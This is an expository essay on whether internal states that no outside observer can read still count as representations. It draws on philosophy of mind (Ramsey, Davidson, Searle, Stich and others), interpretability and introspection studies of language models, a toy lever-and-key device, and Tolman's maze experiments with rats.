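# Identifying representations that nobody can read

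## What makes a representation opaque

A representation is something that stands for something else, as a map stands for a place. Most cognitive scientists hold that brains contain representations, and machine learning researchers use the same word for patterns of numbers inside AI systems. Researchers usually show that a state is a representation by saying what it represents. For example, an experimenter shows people faces and houses, finds a patch of cortex that responds to the faces, and concludes that its activity represents faces. A representation is opaque when nobody outside the system can tell what it represents. The supposed representation may be real, but the same measurements would fit random noise, or a state that alters behaviour without standing for anything, as a fever does. Anyone who believes in an opaque representation therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on knowing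 what it represents, and needs to decide what "representation" still means without that knowledge.

### The working vocabulary

An *internal state* is any measurable condition inside a system, whether or not it represents anything. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) use the phrase in *Use and usability* because it leaves that question open. Their examples are the signal from one small volume of tissue in a brain scan and the value of a unit in an artificial neural network.

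When an internal state represents something, philosophers distinguish the *vehicle*, the physical or numerical thing that does the representing, from the *content*, which is what it stands for. On a map, the vehicle is ink and the content is terrain. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's blog post for AI researchers, points out that people who study the insides of AI models easily blur the two, using "feature" sometimes for a detector in the network and sometimes for what it detects, such as a dog's snout. The distinction matters here because an observer can have a perfect copy of the vehicle without knowing what it represents.

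An artificial neural network computes in stages called *layers*. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and passes on a new list, and the numbers it computes for a given input are its *activations*. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds to the activation it receives. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes this in two steps. A layer that receives the activation *h* first forms *u* = *h* + Attn(*h*), where the attention term brings in information from earlier words. It then passes on *u* + MLP(*u*), where MLP is a small network that treats each word position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position of the prompt into a score for every possible next word. A researcher can copy out all of these numbers exactly, but none of them is labelled with what it represents.

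A *consumer* is the part of a system that takes in a representation and acts on it. Baker and colleagues mostly write "user", and they deliberately keep the definition minimal. The user is whatever receives the state and then performs the task. It may be the next brain area, the whole animal, or an outsider. For example, a login system could treat someone's brain waves as a signature and ignore whatever they represented in the brain. The same vehicle would then have a new consumer and a new content.

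*Misrepresentation* occurs when a representation is wrong about what it stands for. If the activity that normally goes with seeing a face occurs when someone looks at an electrical outlet, it misrepresents the outlet as a face. Philosophers widely treat the possibility of such errors as what separates representations from natural signs like smoke, which cannot misrepresent a fire. This criterion is hard to apply to opaque representations, because nobody can tell that a state is in error without some idea of its content.

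### Unreadable, unreportable, unused

A representation is opaque if outside observers cannot read it. People who write about hidden or inscrutable states often confuse opacity with two other conditions, in which the system cannot report the state or no part of the system uses it. Each of the three conditions can occur without the others.

An encrypted file is a simple example of an unreadable state. A thief can copy every bit of it and still not know what it contains until he finds the key, while the owner's computer opens it easily. Unreadability therefore depends on the observer and what the observer has access to.

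Mental arithmetic in a language model can involve an unreportable representation. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59 using parallel paths, one computing the rough size of the sum and another its exact last digit. When researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the standard method of carrying the 1. The researchers could therefore read a process that Claude itself could not report. Something similar happens in people with blindsight. Some people with damage to the visual cortex have no conscious sight in part of their visual field, yet visual information from that part can still affect what they do.

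Reporting comes in degrees, and it needs a careful definition because a language model can talk fluently about its inner workings in ways that have nothing to do with them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) counts a self-description as introspective only if it is accurate and would change if the internal state changed. The state must also influence the description from within the model, rather than through the model inferring its state from its own earlier output. Finally, the model must register the state internally, beyond having a tendency to say a related word, though Lindsey has only indirect evidence for this condition. In the experiment, Lindsey added a pattern associated with a known concept to a model's activations, then asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. For "all caps", the pattern was the activations on a prompt in capitals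 minus those on a control prompt. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength.

Later work has found the same inconsistent ability. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) replicated the result in two large open-source models, which seemed to guess "apple" by default unless the injection was strong enough. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) used Lindsey's criteria but scored only the first word or word fragment of the model's answer, so the model could not infer the concept from its own earlier output. If the best models miss an injected concept four times in five, a system's failure to report a state is poor evidence that the state is absent.

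Networks that count can contain states they don't use. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision model to count between one and ten black shapes in an image. In the last layers, a probe, which is a small model trained to read one chosen feature from the activations, could recover the count with over 90% accuracy from image patches that contained a shape. Yet replacing the activations at those patches with activations from an image with a different count did not change the model's answer, so by that stage the answer no longer depended on them. In the middle layers, the same kind of swap did change the answer, even though the probe recovered the count poorly there.

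Showing that a state is unused is harder than this suggests. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer networks on strings of nested brackets. A probe could decode each position's nesting depth, with a correlation of about 0.67 between decoded and true depth on the harder versions of the task. Deleting the part of the activations that carried depth did not hurt the networks' performance, but blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points. Further interventions suggested that depth helps determine where the attention goes, so a consumer may have been using depth in a way that the deletion test did not detect.

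### A lever, a key and two doors

A toy device can keep the possibilities cleanly apart, which real networks are too complicated to do. At noon the device detects whether a lever is up (1) or down (0). It tosses a fair coin to get a second bit, the key, and scrambles the lever's position by storing 0 if the lever and key match and 1 if they differ. Anyone with both the stored bit and the key can recover the lever's position. At six o'clock the device opens either a left door or a right door. The device comes in four versions.

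| Version | The stored bit | What sets the door at six |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The lever's position, scrambled with the key | The stored bit, after the device unscrambles it with the key |
| (b) | The lever's position, scrambled with the key | Chance; the device keeps the key but never consults it |
| (c) | A coin toss, unconnected with the lever | Chance |
| (d) | The lever's position, scrambled with the key | A plain copy of the lever's position, kept elsewhere in the device; the scrambled bit does nothing |

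Suppose an onlooker can inspect the stored bit every day but never sees the key. In all four versions, the record looks like a series of coin tosses, half zeros and half ones, whichever way the lever stood. The onlooker cannot read the bit in either (a) or (d), and the door follows the lever in the same way in both. However, the device relies on the bit in (a) and does not use it at all in (d). Flipping the stored bit before six would change the door only in (a).

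Versions (b) and (c) are harder to tell apart, because watching the lever, the stored bit and the door would not help the onlooker, even after a thousand days. They do differ, since in (b) the lever's position can still be recovered from what the device holds, and in (c) it cannot. Whether that difference means (b) contains a representation depends as much on what "representation" means as on the device.

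### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues found the word used in at least three ways across their fields, and they sort these uses into levels. They do not rank the levels, which they think serve different kinds of research.

At Level 1, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something, meaning that the two are statistically dependent, and not by accident. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Much of machine learning uses a similarly permissive notion. Landau and Keren (2026) observe in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that engineers use "representation" for an internal encoding of data without needing an account of what fixes its content. They think this usage is harmless until someone draws conclusions from it about what a model really represents. Level 1 doesn't allow for misrepresentation. A person who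 puts on prism glasses reaches to the wrong side of a cup, but their visual states carry as much information about the cup as before. Level 1 also doesn't determine exactly what a state represents. For example, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to an edge in the image depends equally on the boundary of an object and on a scrap of texture.

At Level 2, the information must be usable, meaning relevant to the system's goals, in a format that some later stage could exploit, or both. Researchers often test the format with a linear decoder, which can only add up weighted measurements, on the assumption that one further stage of brain or network could do as much. The retina's output contains the identity of the object in view, but in a form too tangled for a linear decoder to extract. Baker and colleagues say that whether this output represents the object depends on the decoder one has in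 mind. A person's retina might represent objects for that person, whose brain can do the untangling, but not for an eavesdropper with less computing power. They compare this to an encrypted file, which could be said to represent its original contents only for those who have the key and the means to use it.

At Level 3, a representation must be used, meaning that it affects later processing or behaviour. Neuroscientists think one area of the monkey's visual cortex represents the direction of motion partly because interfering with it changes the monkey's judgements of direction. But an effect alone is not enough. A stroke might disrupt a frog's prey-catching without having any content, whereas stimulating the right neurons might make the frog snap at a worm that is not there. A weakness of Level 3 is that it leaves out states that become useful only later, such as a foreign phrase that someone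 has memorised by sound and will understand only after a year of lessons.

Whether the lever device's stored bit qualifies as a representation depends on the level applied. Taken alone, the bit fails Level 1 in every version because it is statistically independent of the lever. Taken together with the key, it passes in (a), (b) and (d) but not in (c). The bit meets Level 2 in those same three versions, but only for a user who may consult the key. It meets Level 3 only in (a). The stored bit in (a) therefore functions as a representation even though, by itself, it carries no information about what it represents. This fits the paper's remark that something can meet a later level without meeting an earlier one.

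Level 3 is also where opacity does the least harm, because an experimenter can establish that a state is in use before knowing its content. In a similar case, biologists have known for decades which part of a frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and makes the tongue snap, but they still argue over whether the content is closer to "frog food" or to "small moving object".

### What researchers count as a representation

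In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) tested whether specialists share a working standard even if they cannot state it. They sent 14,338 recruitment emails, many of which university servers blocked, and also advertised the survey online. 736 people completed it, and after exclusions the analysis covered 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. Each participant read four short accounts of an invented brain-imaging study, in which a neuron or a brain area responded to pictures of faces. Instead of giving definitions, participants rated six descriptions of the response on a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Three descriptions used the language of representation (the activity *represents*, *is about* or *identifies* the stimulus), two were causal (it *responds to* or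 *processes* the stimulus), and one was that it *carries information* about the stimulus.

A very large majority in all three disciplines said yes when asked directly whether cognition involves representations. When given a particular case, neuroscientists and psychologists accepted the causal descriptions and the one about information, but their average answer for "represents" was "neither agree nor disagree". These answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two opposed camps.

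Changing the story had little effect on participants' answers. It made no difference whether the response came from a single neuron or a whole area. Psychologists were more willing to call the response a representation when the area responded only to faces than when it also responded to houses. Neuroscientists showed the same tendency, but it was not statistically significant. Telling participants that a wider network used the response, which is roughly what Level 3 requires, had no detectable effect on their willingness to call it a representation. When a face area responded once to a house, neuroscientists and psychologists declined to say that it had misrepresented the house, although Favela and Machery had predicted that they would say so.

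Favela and Machery concluded that the concept of representation is both unclear and confused, and that scientists may need to reform it or drop it. Their finding about misrepresentation is the weakest support for this conclusion. A reader commenting on their *Precis of “Investigating the Concept of Representation”* (2024) suggested that scientists might want to know more about a brain area before concluding that it misrepresents something, and Favela and Machery granted that their data could not rule this out. The sample also leaves out AI researchers, who may well use the word more loosely.

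Richmond (2023), in *Commentary: Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, accepts the survey's results but rejects the conclusion drawn from them. The survey shows that scientists cannot confidently sort brain activity into representations and non-representations, but Richmond points out that sorting is only one use of a concept. Engineers model traffic with fluid mechanics, and their hesitation to call traffic a fluid would be no objection to doing so. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, likewise take the ambiguity as a sign of a science in progress. Favela and Machery themselves have softened their position. When they appeared on a podcast from The Transmitter (2025), the host described a follow-up piece in which they argued that loose usage may be acceptable and may even help researchers in different disciplines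 talk to each other.

Richmond's defence works best where the content is not in doubt. Every participant in the survey knew that the pictures showed faces, and a neuroscientist who calls the response a representation of faces loses little if a colleague prefers to say that the area responds to faces. That alternative description is not available in version (b) of the lever device, because the onlooker could not detect any response to the lever in the stored bit. Nothing acts on the bit either, and whether it represents the lever's position depends entirely on which of the competing standards one adopts.

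## Whether a representation needs a reader

The standards conflict over version (b) of the lever device largely because philosophers disagree over what a representation has to do, and for whom. If a mechanism inside the system can do all the necessary reading, a state could represent something and still be opaque to everyone outside. But if a state counts as a representation only when somebody can state what it represents, opaque representations do not exist.

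### The job description challenge

Ramsey (2007) argued in *Representation Reconsidered* that cognitive scientists use the word "representation" far too freely. As a graduate student in the 1980s, he asked neural network modellers how the units in their networks served as representations, and often got a shrug and the reply "what else could they be doing?" His "job description challenge" is to explain what a state does in a physical system that makes it a representation rather than just a cause.

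In the book's opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, Ramsey compares the claim that a state is a representation with a biologist's claim that a structure in an organism is a pump. If the biologist can say only that the structure absorbs a chemical, it is a sponge, even if the theory calls it a pump. Similarly, a state that only passes an effect from stimulus to behaviour is a relay, or causal mediator.

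A loose definition will not meet the challenge. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, proposed that X designates Y for a process if the process's behavior depends on Y when it takes in X. Ramsey replies that his digestive system sometimes takes in a cold beer, and how it then behaves depends on what he has already eaten. By Newell's definition, the beer would designate his earlier meal.

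Ramsey also separates a representation's job from the source of its content. A compass needle's content is magnetic north because its position depends on magnetic north, but it serves as a representation because people use it to find their way. Someone could understand the magnetism without knowing that anyone navigates with a compass. Conversely, driftwood on an uninhabited beach might happen to lie in the shape of a map to a nearby lake, but Ramsey thinks it represents nothing until somebody uses it as a map.

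The nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Peirce held that a sign always involves an interpreter as well as an object. This is awkward for anyone who wants representations inside a brain, where there is nobody to read them. In a passage that Ramsey quotes, Daniel Dennett explains that if every inner representation needs an interpreter who understands it, psychologists have to put a little person in the head and then explain that person's understanding too. Dennett's solution is to divide the interpreter into parts that each understand less, down to parts that understand nothing. The unscrambling mechanism in version (a) of the lever device, which compares two bits and moves a door, is a part that understands nothing.

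Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, doubts that current theories can explain how a system first comes to represent anything. Wu argues that the leading theories of mind all rely at some step on concepts that apply only to a system that already represents things. The states Wu has in mind must be directed at something, later processing must be sensitive to what they are about, and they must be able to be wrong in a way that counts as a failure within the system's own organisation, not only in an observer's judgement. Even if Wu is right, the problem concerns the origin of representation and doesn't show that a working system needs an outside reader. The third condition counts against that need, since an observer's judgement of error is not enough to meet it.

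Ramsey separates a representation's job from its content, which leaves some room for opaque representations, because a researcher might establish the job before discovering the content. But he also requires that the content be relevant to how the system uses the state. An onlooker can show that the door depends on the stored bit in version (a) by flipping it, but a relay would pass the same test. To show that the system uses the bit as a stand-in for something, the onlooker would need at least a rough idea of what kind of thing that is.

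### Five accounts applied to the lever device

Philosophers have proposed several job descriptions for representations, and whether the device's stored bit counts as a representation depends on which one is used. The answers below assume that an engineer built versions (a) and (d) so that the door would follow the lever.

Fred Dretske's *informational* account begins with natural signs. A tree's rings carry information about its age whether or not anyone counts them. Such an indicator becomes a representation when a system comes to use it, for example through learning, to control behaviour because of what it indicates. In the lever device, only the stored bit and the key together can indicate the lever's position. In (a) the engineer connected the pair to the door because it indicates that position, so the pair is a representation and the bit is half of one. In (b) and (d) the pair controls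 nothing, and in (c) it indicates nothing. Ramsey thinks Dretske asks the right questions but reduces representation to conditions that are not recognisably representational, so that a state could meet them and still be a relay.

On Ruth Millikan's *consumer-based* account, a state represents the condition that has to hold for its consumer to do its job in the normal way. In (a) the consumer is the mechanism that unscrambles the bit and sets the door, and it works as intended only if the bit and key match the lever. A consumer's job depends on its history, so whether the bit in (b) counts as a representation depends on how the device came about. If the device is a copy of (a) whose door linkage has rusted through, the bit may keep its function, as a failing heart still has the function of pumping blood. If the maker never intended anything to use the bit, it has no such function. Ramsey objects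 that Millikan doesn't make clear what counts as consumption inside a system. She also seems to allow that the adrenalin released in a threatening situation is a sort of representation, which he finds hard to accept.

On a *structural* account, which Ramsey favours, a state represents by being part of a model whose layout mirrors that of its target. He illustrates this with two driverless cars on an S-shaped track. One has a rod at the side, and when the wall pushes the rod in, the wheels turn away from the wall. The other has a groove shaped like the track, and a rudder moving along the groove steers the wheels. Ramsey counts the groove as a map and the rod as a relay. A single stored bit has no parts that could mirror anything, so in (a) it is more like the rod, and in the other versions it does not steer anything.

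Dennett's *interpretationist* account starts from the whole system. An observer adopts the "intentional stance" by treating a system as a rational agent and predicting what it will do from the beliefs and goals it ought to have. Almost anything can be described this way. Ramsey notes that one can describe a rock as believing that it should sit very still. The description is informative only when it predicts something that would otherwise be hard to predict. In (a) and (d), an observer could predict what the door does every evening by supposing that the device knows where the lever was at noon. In (b) and (c), that supposition would be useless. The stored bit is idle in (d), but the verdict is the same as for (a) because it concerns the whole device and not the bit.

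On Frances Egan's *deflationary* account, the internal states exist but their content explains nothing. Heemskerk (2025) sets out her argument in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* in order to answer it. For Egan, the "theory proper" of a mental ability consists of the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the algorithms and structures that compute it, and the regular correlations between internal states and the surroundings. These are enough to explain why the system succeeds and why it sometimes fails. The content is a "gloss" that researchers add for their readers. For example, a neuroscientist might say that a patch of cortex represents faces because people want to know about face recognition, even though the patch correlates just as well with two dots above a curved line.

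Egan allows that content could belong to the theory proper if scientists told states apart partly by their content, and if a natural relation, rather than the researcher's convenience, determined what that content was. She thinks neither condition is typically met. Her theory of version (a) would describe how the device scrambles and unscrambles the bit. Adding that the stored bit represents the lever would help readers follow the theory without extending it. On this view, a supposed opaque representation is a structure that nobody has yet found a helpful way to describe.

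Heemskerk accepts both conditions and argues that some neuroscience meets them. His example is Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition, in which he thinks the researchers did distinguish states by their content. He requires that a change in content change either what the system does or how it does it. He also argues that the system's own capacity to discriminate and decode determines the content. The relevant reader would then be a part of the system, not the neuroscientist.

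| Account | (a) Scrambled bit sets the door | (b) Scrambled bit, never used | (c) Coin toss | (d) A plain copy sets the door | Reader required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational (Dretske) | Yes, together with the key | No | No | No | A mechanism that the state controls |
| Consumer-based (Millikan) | Yes | Only if something had the job of using it | No | Only if something had the job of using it | A consumer inside the system |
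| Structural (Ramsey) | No, it is a relay | No | No | No | A mechanism that relies on the model |
| Interpretationist (Dennett) | Yes, for the device as a whole | No | No | Yes, for the device as a whole | A possible interpreter |
| Deflationary (Egan) | A working part, whose content is a gloss | An idle part | An idle part | An idle part | A theorist, for the content only |

Three of the five accounts require something inside the system to use the state, and none of those three mentions an outside observer. Dennett requires only a possible interpreter, since the pattern in the door's behaviour would be there even if nobody looked for it. Only Egan makes content depend on what actual people find it useful to say, and her explanation of how the device works does not depend on them.

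If a state's content depends on its history, an outsider may also be unable to read it even with a perfect measurement of the present. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact duplicate of a person, which philosophers call Swampman. On the older historical theories, Swampman's brain states would have no content because they would have no past. Landau and Keren describe a less strict view from Nicholas Shea, who thinks these states could gain content once Swampman had interacted with its surroundings and learned from success and failure. Even on Shea's view, two identical devices could differ in content on the day the second one appeared.

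AI systems raise a similar difficulty. A conference abstract, *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), points out that most of these systems have no direct contact with the world and learn from text and photographs that people produced. It is also unclear whether their training is the kind of selection that gives a state a function. Their states might therefore represent human descriptions of things rather than the things themselves. A researcher looking only for features of the world could then fail to read a state that had definite content.

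### Davidson on languages that nobody could translate

The best-known argument for requiring an outside reader concerns languages. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued against the idea that people might think in ways so different that no translation between them was possible. If his argument also applies to internal states, a state that we could never interpret would not be a representation.

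Davidson begins with a short argument that he finds tempting. Any evidence that we could not interpret some activity would also be evidence that the activity was not speech. He believes the conclusion, but he thinks this argument does little more than make translatability part of the definition of a language. His longer argument is as follows.

1. To treat an activity as speech, an interpreter has to credit the speaker with many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions.
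2. An interpreter cannot credit anyone with attitudes that fine without translating their words.
3. Anyone who hopes to recognise a language without translating it must therefore use some other test. The usual proposals are that a language organises the world or experience, or that it fits them.
4. Organising will not do as a test. People can organise only a collection of separate things, and a language that picked out the same things as ours would be a language very like our own.
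5. Fitting all possible evidence amounts to being true, so the remaining test is whether the supposed language is largely true but not translatable.
6. We have no understanding of truth, as it applies to a language, that is independent of translation.
7. The idea of a language that we could not translate at all therefore makes no sense.

Davidson supports the fourth step by asking what it would mean to organise a closet without arranging the shoes and shirts inside it. The sixth step relies on the logician Alfred Tarski's test for a theory of truth. The theory must yield a statement of the form "this sentence is true if and only if ..." for every sentence of the language it covers. The sentence itself, or its translation into the theorist's own language, fills the blank. Applying the test to a foreign language therefore requires translating it.

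A chain of translators would not avoid the argument. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians tell us that they can translate Plutonian, which we cannot. Davidson replies that we would have to wonder whether we were right to think the Saturnians were talking about translation.

Thomas Nagel replies in *The View from Nowhere* that this kind of reasoning makes reality depend on human capacities. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* formulates the view that Nagel attacks as a "conceivability thesis", which says that, necessarily, if something exists, then one of us could conceive that it exists. "One of us" means anyone whose mental capacities are not significantly better or worse than Nagel's own. Nagel asks us to imagine people with a permanent mental age of nine, who will never be able to conceive of some things that other humans understand. If no one cleverer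 existed, a philosopher among them could use Davidson's reasoning to rule out relativity theory, and would be wrong. Nagel sees no reason to assume that we are in a better position.

Nagel's case damages some uses of Davidson's argument more than others. The nine-year-olds could translate much of what an adult said about food or the weather, so translation would fail only partially, and Davidson accepts partial failures. He thinks we can make sense of a local breakdown in translation because the successful translation around it shows what has failed. An opaque state in a brain that researchers can otherwise partly read is a local breakdown of this kind. Davidson's argument, if it works, applies to a mind or language in which nothing is interpretable.

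The sixth step is also open to question on its own terms. Tarski's test requires a theorist to translate a sentence before stating its truth conditions, but it doesn't follow that the sentence has those conditions only because some theorist could state them. Davidson moves from how we could recognise a language to what makes something a language, and he needs a reason to connect the two. Versions (b) and (c) of the lever device, which the onlooker cannot tell apart, show that information, at least, can depend on facts an onlooker could not recognise.

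Davidson has such a reason in the case of speech. He argues that an interpreter who knows only which sentences a speaker accepts as true has to work out what the speaker means and what the speaker believes at the same time. If a companion watches a ketch, a two-masted boat, sail past and admires the "yawl", he may have misjudged the position of one of its masts, or he may just use the word differently. An interpreter can make progress only by assuming that the speaker is right about most things, which Davidson calls charity. But this procedure is for creatures that hold sentences true, and neither a cell in the visual cortex nor a stored bit does that. The first two steps of the argument therefore don't apply to them, and extending it to internal states in general would need an independent case.

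### Searle's connection principle

John Searle proposed a different reader, the subject who has the state. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he reworked his 1990 argument for the *connection principle*, which is that an unconscious state can be about something only if it is the sort of state that could in principle become conscious.

The argument depends on *aspectual shape*, the particular way in which a thought presents its object. A man can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O, even though they are the same stuff, because he thinks of it as water and may not know that it is H₂O. Searle says that every real belief, desire or perception has an aspectual shape, and that this shape must matter to the person in that state. He contrasts such states with cases in which people only talk as if something had a mind, as when they say that water running downhill looks for the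 easiest route. If the water's behavior counted as mental, then everything would.

Searle next asks what gives an unconscious belief its aspectual shape. Behaviour cannot, because anyone who looks for water is also looking for H₂O. Asking the person which of the two they want does not help, since an observer would still have to establish what they meant by each word. Searle says that facts about neurons, described only in neural terms, are no better. A perfect brain scanner might let a scientist infer that someone wanted water, but only by using a law that connects firing patterns with desires.

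Yet someone in a dreamless sleep still believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado, though nothing is in their head at that moment except neurons and neural activity. Searle thinks the only way to reconcile these points is to say that the sleeping brain has the belief because it can produce a conscious thought with the right aspectual shape. He compares this with calling a liquid a poison, which describes a chemical by what it can do. Damage or repression may prevent the thought from ever occurring, but the brain must still have the capacity to produce it. On his view, a state that could not become conscious even in principle would be no more mental than the insulation on a nerve fibre.

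Searle's principle would rule out only states that their owner can never access. These include much of what cognitive scientists study, such as the unconscious rules of grammar that linguists propose. The principle would still allow states that outsiders cannot read. If Searle is right, observers always have to infer the aspectual shape of other people's thoughts, because nothing they can measure amounts to it. His argument is therefore more about unreportable states than opaque ones.

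Searle raises an objection himself, imagining a group of people whose brains enter exactly the state that accompanies wanting water in everyone else. They go and find water, but because of how their brains are built, they never become aware of the desire. Searle replies that their desire is still accessible in principle. The same brain state produces awareness in other people, so something must be blocking that awareness in this group.

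Commentators on the 1990 article extended this reply to people in general. English speakers pronounce the "ng" in "finger" and "singer" differently, and may be following a rule that none of them can bring to mind. Suppose some other people were aware of following the rule, and their brains were in the same state as ours when they followed it. By Searle's reasoning, our access to the rule would be blocked, and the rule would be accessible to us in principle too. A similar argument could be made about any unconscious state that a psychologist might propose, so the principle would no longer exclude anything. The commentators added that cognitive scientists care little whether Searle calls such states mental, as long as they are representations. They also suggested that the brain constructs an aspectual shape when it retrieves a memory, much as a computer adds margins and line breaks to a stored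 file when it displays it.

Searle also discusses an objection from Ned Block, who asked why there could not be a "zombie" that had beliefs and desires but was never conscious. Searle answers with W. V. Quine's argument that all the facts about a speaker's behaviour are compatible with conflicting translations. He argues that a zombie would have nothing beyond such facts to determine whether it wanted water or H₂O, so it would want neither. This assumes that the zombie's internal workings could not settle the question, but an advocate of a consumer-based account would say that they could. For example, one of its states might guide only its drinking, while another might also feed into its calculations about chemical reactions.

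Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, tried to find a version of the principle that was both plausible and in conflict with cognitive science. If the principle means only that we can imagine any unconscious state being conscious, cognitive scientists have no reason to object. They also have no reason to object if it means that some other thought with the same content could be conscious, because linguists consciously think about the rules that they believe other people follow unconsciously. To conflict with cognitive science, the principle must mean that each particular unconscious state could itself have been conscious.

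Fodor and Lepore argue that this strong version may be false for reasons unrelated to content. Becoming conscious changes what a state can do, and a large enough change may make it a different state. Their example is a word on the tip of the tongue. People trying to recall such a word guess its first letter and number of syllables much better than chance, and a standard explanation is that the memory of the word is active but below the threshold for awareness. When the word finally comes, the memory follows different laws and has different effects. Perhaps no state of nearly remembering a word could have been a state of remembering it, just as a particular whisper perhaps could not have been a shout.

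They concede that this is a technical objection. Their more general complaint is that Searle never explains how consciousness gives a thought its aspectual shape. In their view, he relies on potential consciousness because he cannot think of anything else that would separate real thoughts from as-if ones. This complaint is serious because Searle's whole argument depends on the claim that nothing about neurons or their use could give a thought its aspectual shape.

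### Stich on states below belief

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), Stephen Stich had already distinguished conscious from unconscious states without denying that the unconscious ones represent things. He calls states *subdoxastic* if they help to produce beliefs but are not themselves beliefs. In depth perception, for example, the visual system uses small differences between the images in the two eyes to estimate how far away things are. A person comes to believe that a cup is within reach but has no beliefs about those differences.

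According to Stich, beliefs have two features that subdoxastic states lack. People have conscious access to their beliefs, and beliefs are *inferentially integrated*, meaning that one belief can combine with almost any other to produce a third. Someone who believes that the cup is within the baby's reach, and that anything within the baby's reach is in danger, will conclude that the cup is in danger and move it. By contrast, the visual system's measurement of the difference between the two eyes' images contributes to the perception of depth and to very little else. Gilbert Harman denied any real distinction between the two sorts of state, but Stich argues that psychologists have good reason to keep it.

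A state may be reportable without being integrated with a person's other beliefs. A later blog post, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes someone who has conscious access to a representation of a principle of syntax and would judge the principle true. This person also believes that if the principle is true, Chomsky is mistaken, but is not disposed to conclude that he is. The post identifies subdoxastic states by the role they are disposed to play in unconscious representational processes, which is close to the opposite of Searle's approach.

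Subdoxastic states fit the consumer-based account well because they have a reader, though it is one subsystem and not the whole person. Their isolation makes them hard to identify from outside. An observer can compare the many kinds of behaviour that a belief affects, but a state that feeds a single process leaves much less evidence. For example, it may be difficult to tell whether the visual system represents a difference between two images, a distance, or something in between.

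### Unreadable to whom

Whether any of these arguments excludes a state that is unreadable in principle depends, as with the encrypted file, on what the reader has access to. Someone who could take all of version (a) apart would find the key and the mechanism that applies it, and could then read the bit as the device does. On any account that requires a consumer inside the system, a representation in use comes with a physical method for using it. A sufficiently well-informed observer could study that method, so the representation is unlikely to be unreadable to every possible observer. On these accounts, however, being readable is a consequence of being used, not a condition of being a representation. They allow a state to be unreadable to every observer who will ever exist, because the evidence of its history is gone or because its content is beyond them in the way Nagel describes.

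Davidson and Dennett come closest to excluding unreadable states altogether, but they exclude only a speaker or system that makes no sense to any interpreter. Neither gives a reason why every state inside an intelligible system should be intelligible too. Egan does exclude opaque content, because she holds that a state has no content until somebody finds it useful to assign one, but her theory keeps the state itself and its role in the system. Searle's argument excludes states that their owners could never become aware of, if one accepts his claim that only consciousness can supply an aspectual shape.

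Ramsey's challenge does not rule out opaque representations either, though it makes them hard to establish. Suppose version (a) destroyed its key every evening as soon as the door had opened. The device would still have used the stored bit to set the door at six o'clock, but nobody who later found the bit on its own could recover the lever's position from it. An investigator who arrived the next morning could not show that it had ever been more than a random bit.

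## Inferring hidden representations from behaviour

Psychologists inferred from behaviour that people and animals have inner representations long before anyone could record from a brain cell in a moving animal. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought this reasoning was empty. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), he complained that nobody can observe the idea behind a remark independently of the remark, so psychologists can give the idea whatever properties their explanation needs. Aizawa quotes him in *The Evidence for Representations*: "We evidently construct the ideas at will from the behavior to be explained."

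Suppose a parrot says "cracker" and its owner explains this by saying the parrot has an idea of a cracker. If the word is the only evidence for the idea, the owner has explained nothing. This is Skinner's complaint, and it applies even more strongly to an opaque representation. The owner's claim could at least turn out to be wrong, for instance if the parrot ignores crackers. Someone who posits a representation with unknown content hasn't made a claim that could be proved wrong in this way.

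Nanay, in *Entity realism about Mental Representations*, quotes passages in which Skinner expects physiologists to describe what happens inside an organism between a stimulus and a response. But Skinner argued that their discoveries could not overturn a law of behaviour. If the stimulus determines the neural process, and the neural process determines the response, then a law already connects the stimulus to the response. This argument works better for a knee jerk than for an animal that acts on something it came across a week earlier, because in the second case the psychologist has to say what the earlier experience changed.

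### Tolman's rats

In 1948, the psychologist Edward Tolman argued that rats find their way with "cognitive maps". Many of his colleagues thought instead that a rat learns a maze by strengthening connections between particular stimuli and particular turns. Nobody could look for such a map in the brain at the time, so Tolman based his case on experiments in mazes.

Hugh Blodgett ran three groups of rats through a maze with six junctions, once a day. The first group found food at the end every time, and its errors fell gradually. The second found no food in the maze for the first six days and ate later in the home cage. The third found none in the maze for the first two days. The second and third groups improved little while the maze had no food, but their errors dropped sharply the day after they first found it. Tolman concluded that they had been learning the layout before then but had no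 reason to avoid wrong turns.

Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt used a Y-shaped maze with water at the end of the right arm and food at the end of the left. Their rats explored it when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. The experimenters then made some of the rats hungry and the others thirsty. On the first trial, the hungry rats went left more often than right and the thirsty rats did the reverse, so the same exploration had prepared them to find either food or water.

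Tolman's own experiment, with Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish, tested whether rats knew where the food was or only how to get there. In three trials a night for four nights, the rats learned to cross a round table, enter an alley on the far side and follow a bent route to the food. The experimenters then blocked the alley and added 18 new paths that fanned out from the table. Each rat tried a few inches of several paths before running all the way down one. About 36% chose the path that ended within a few inches of where the food had been, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

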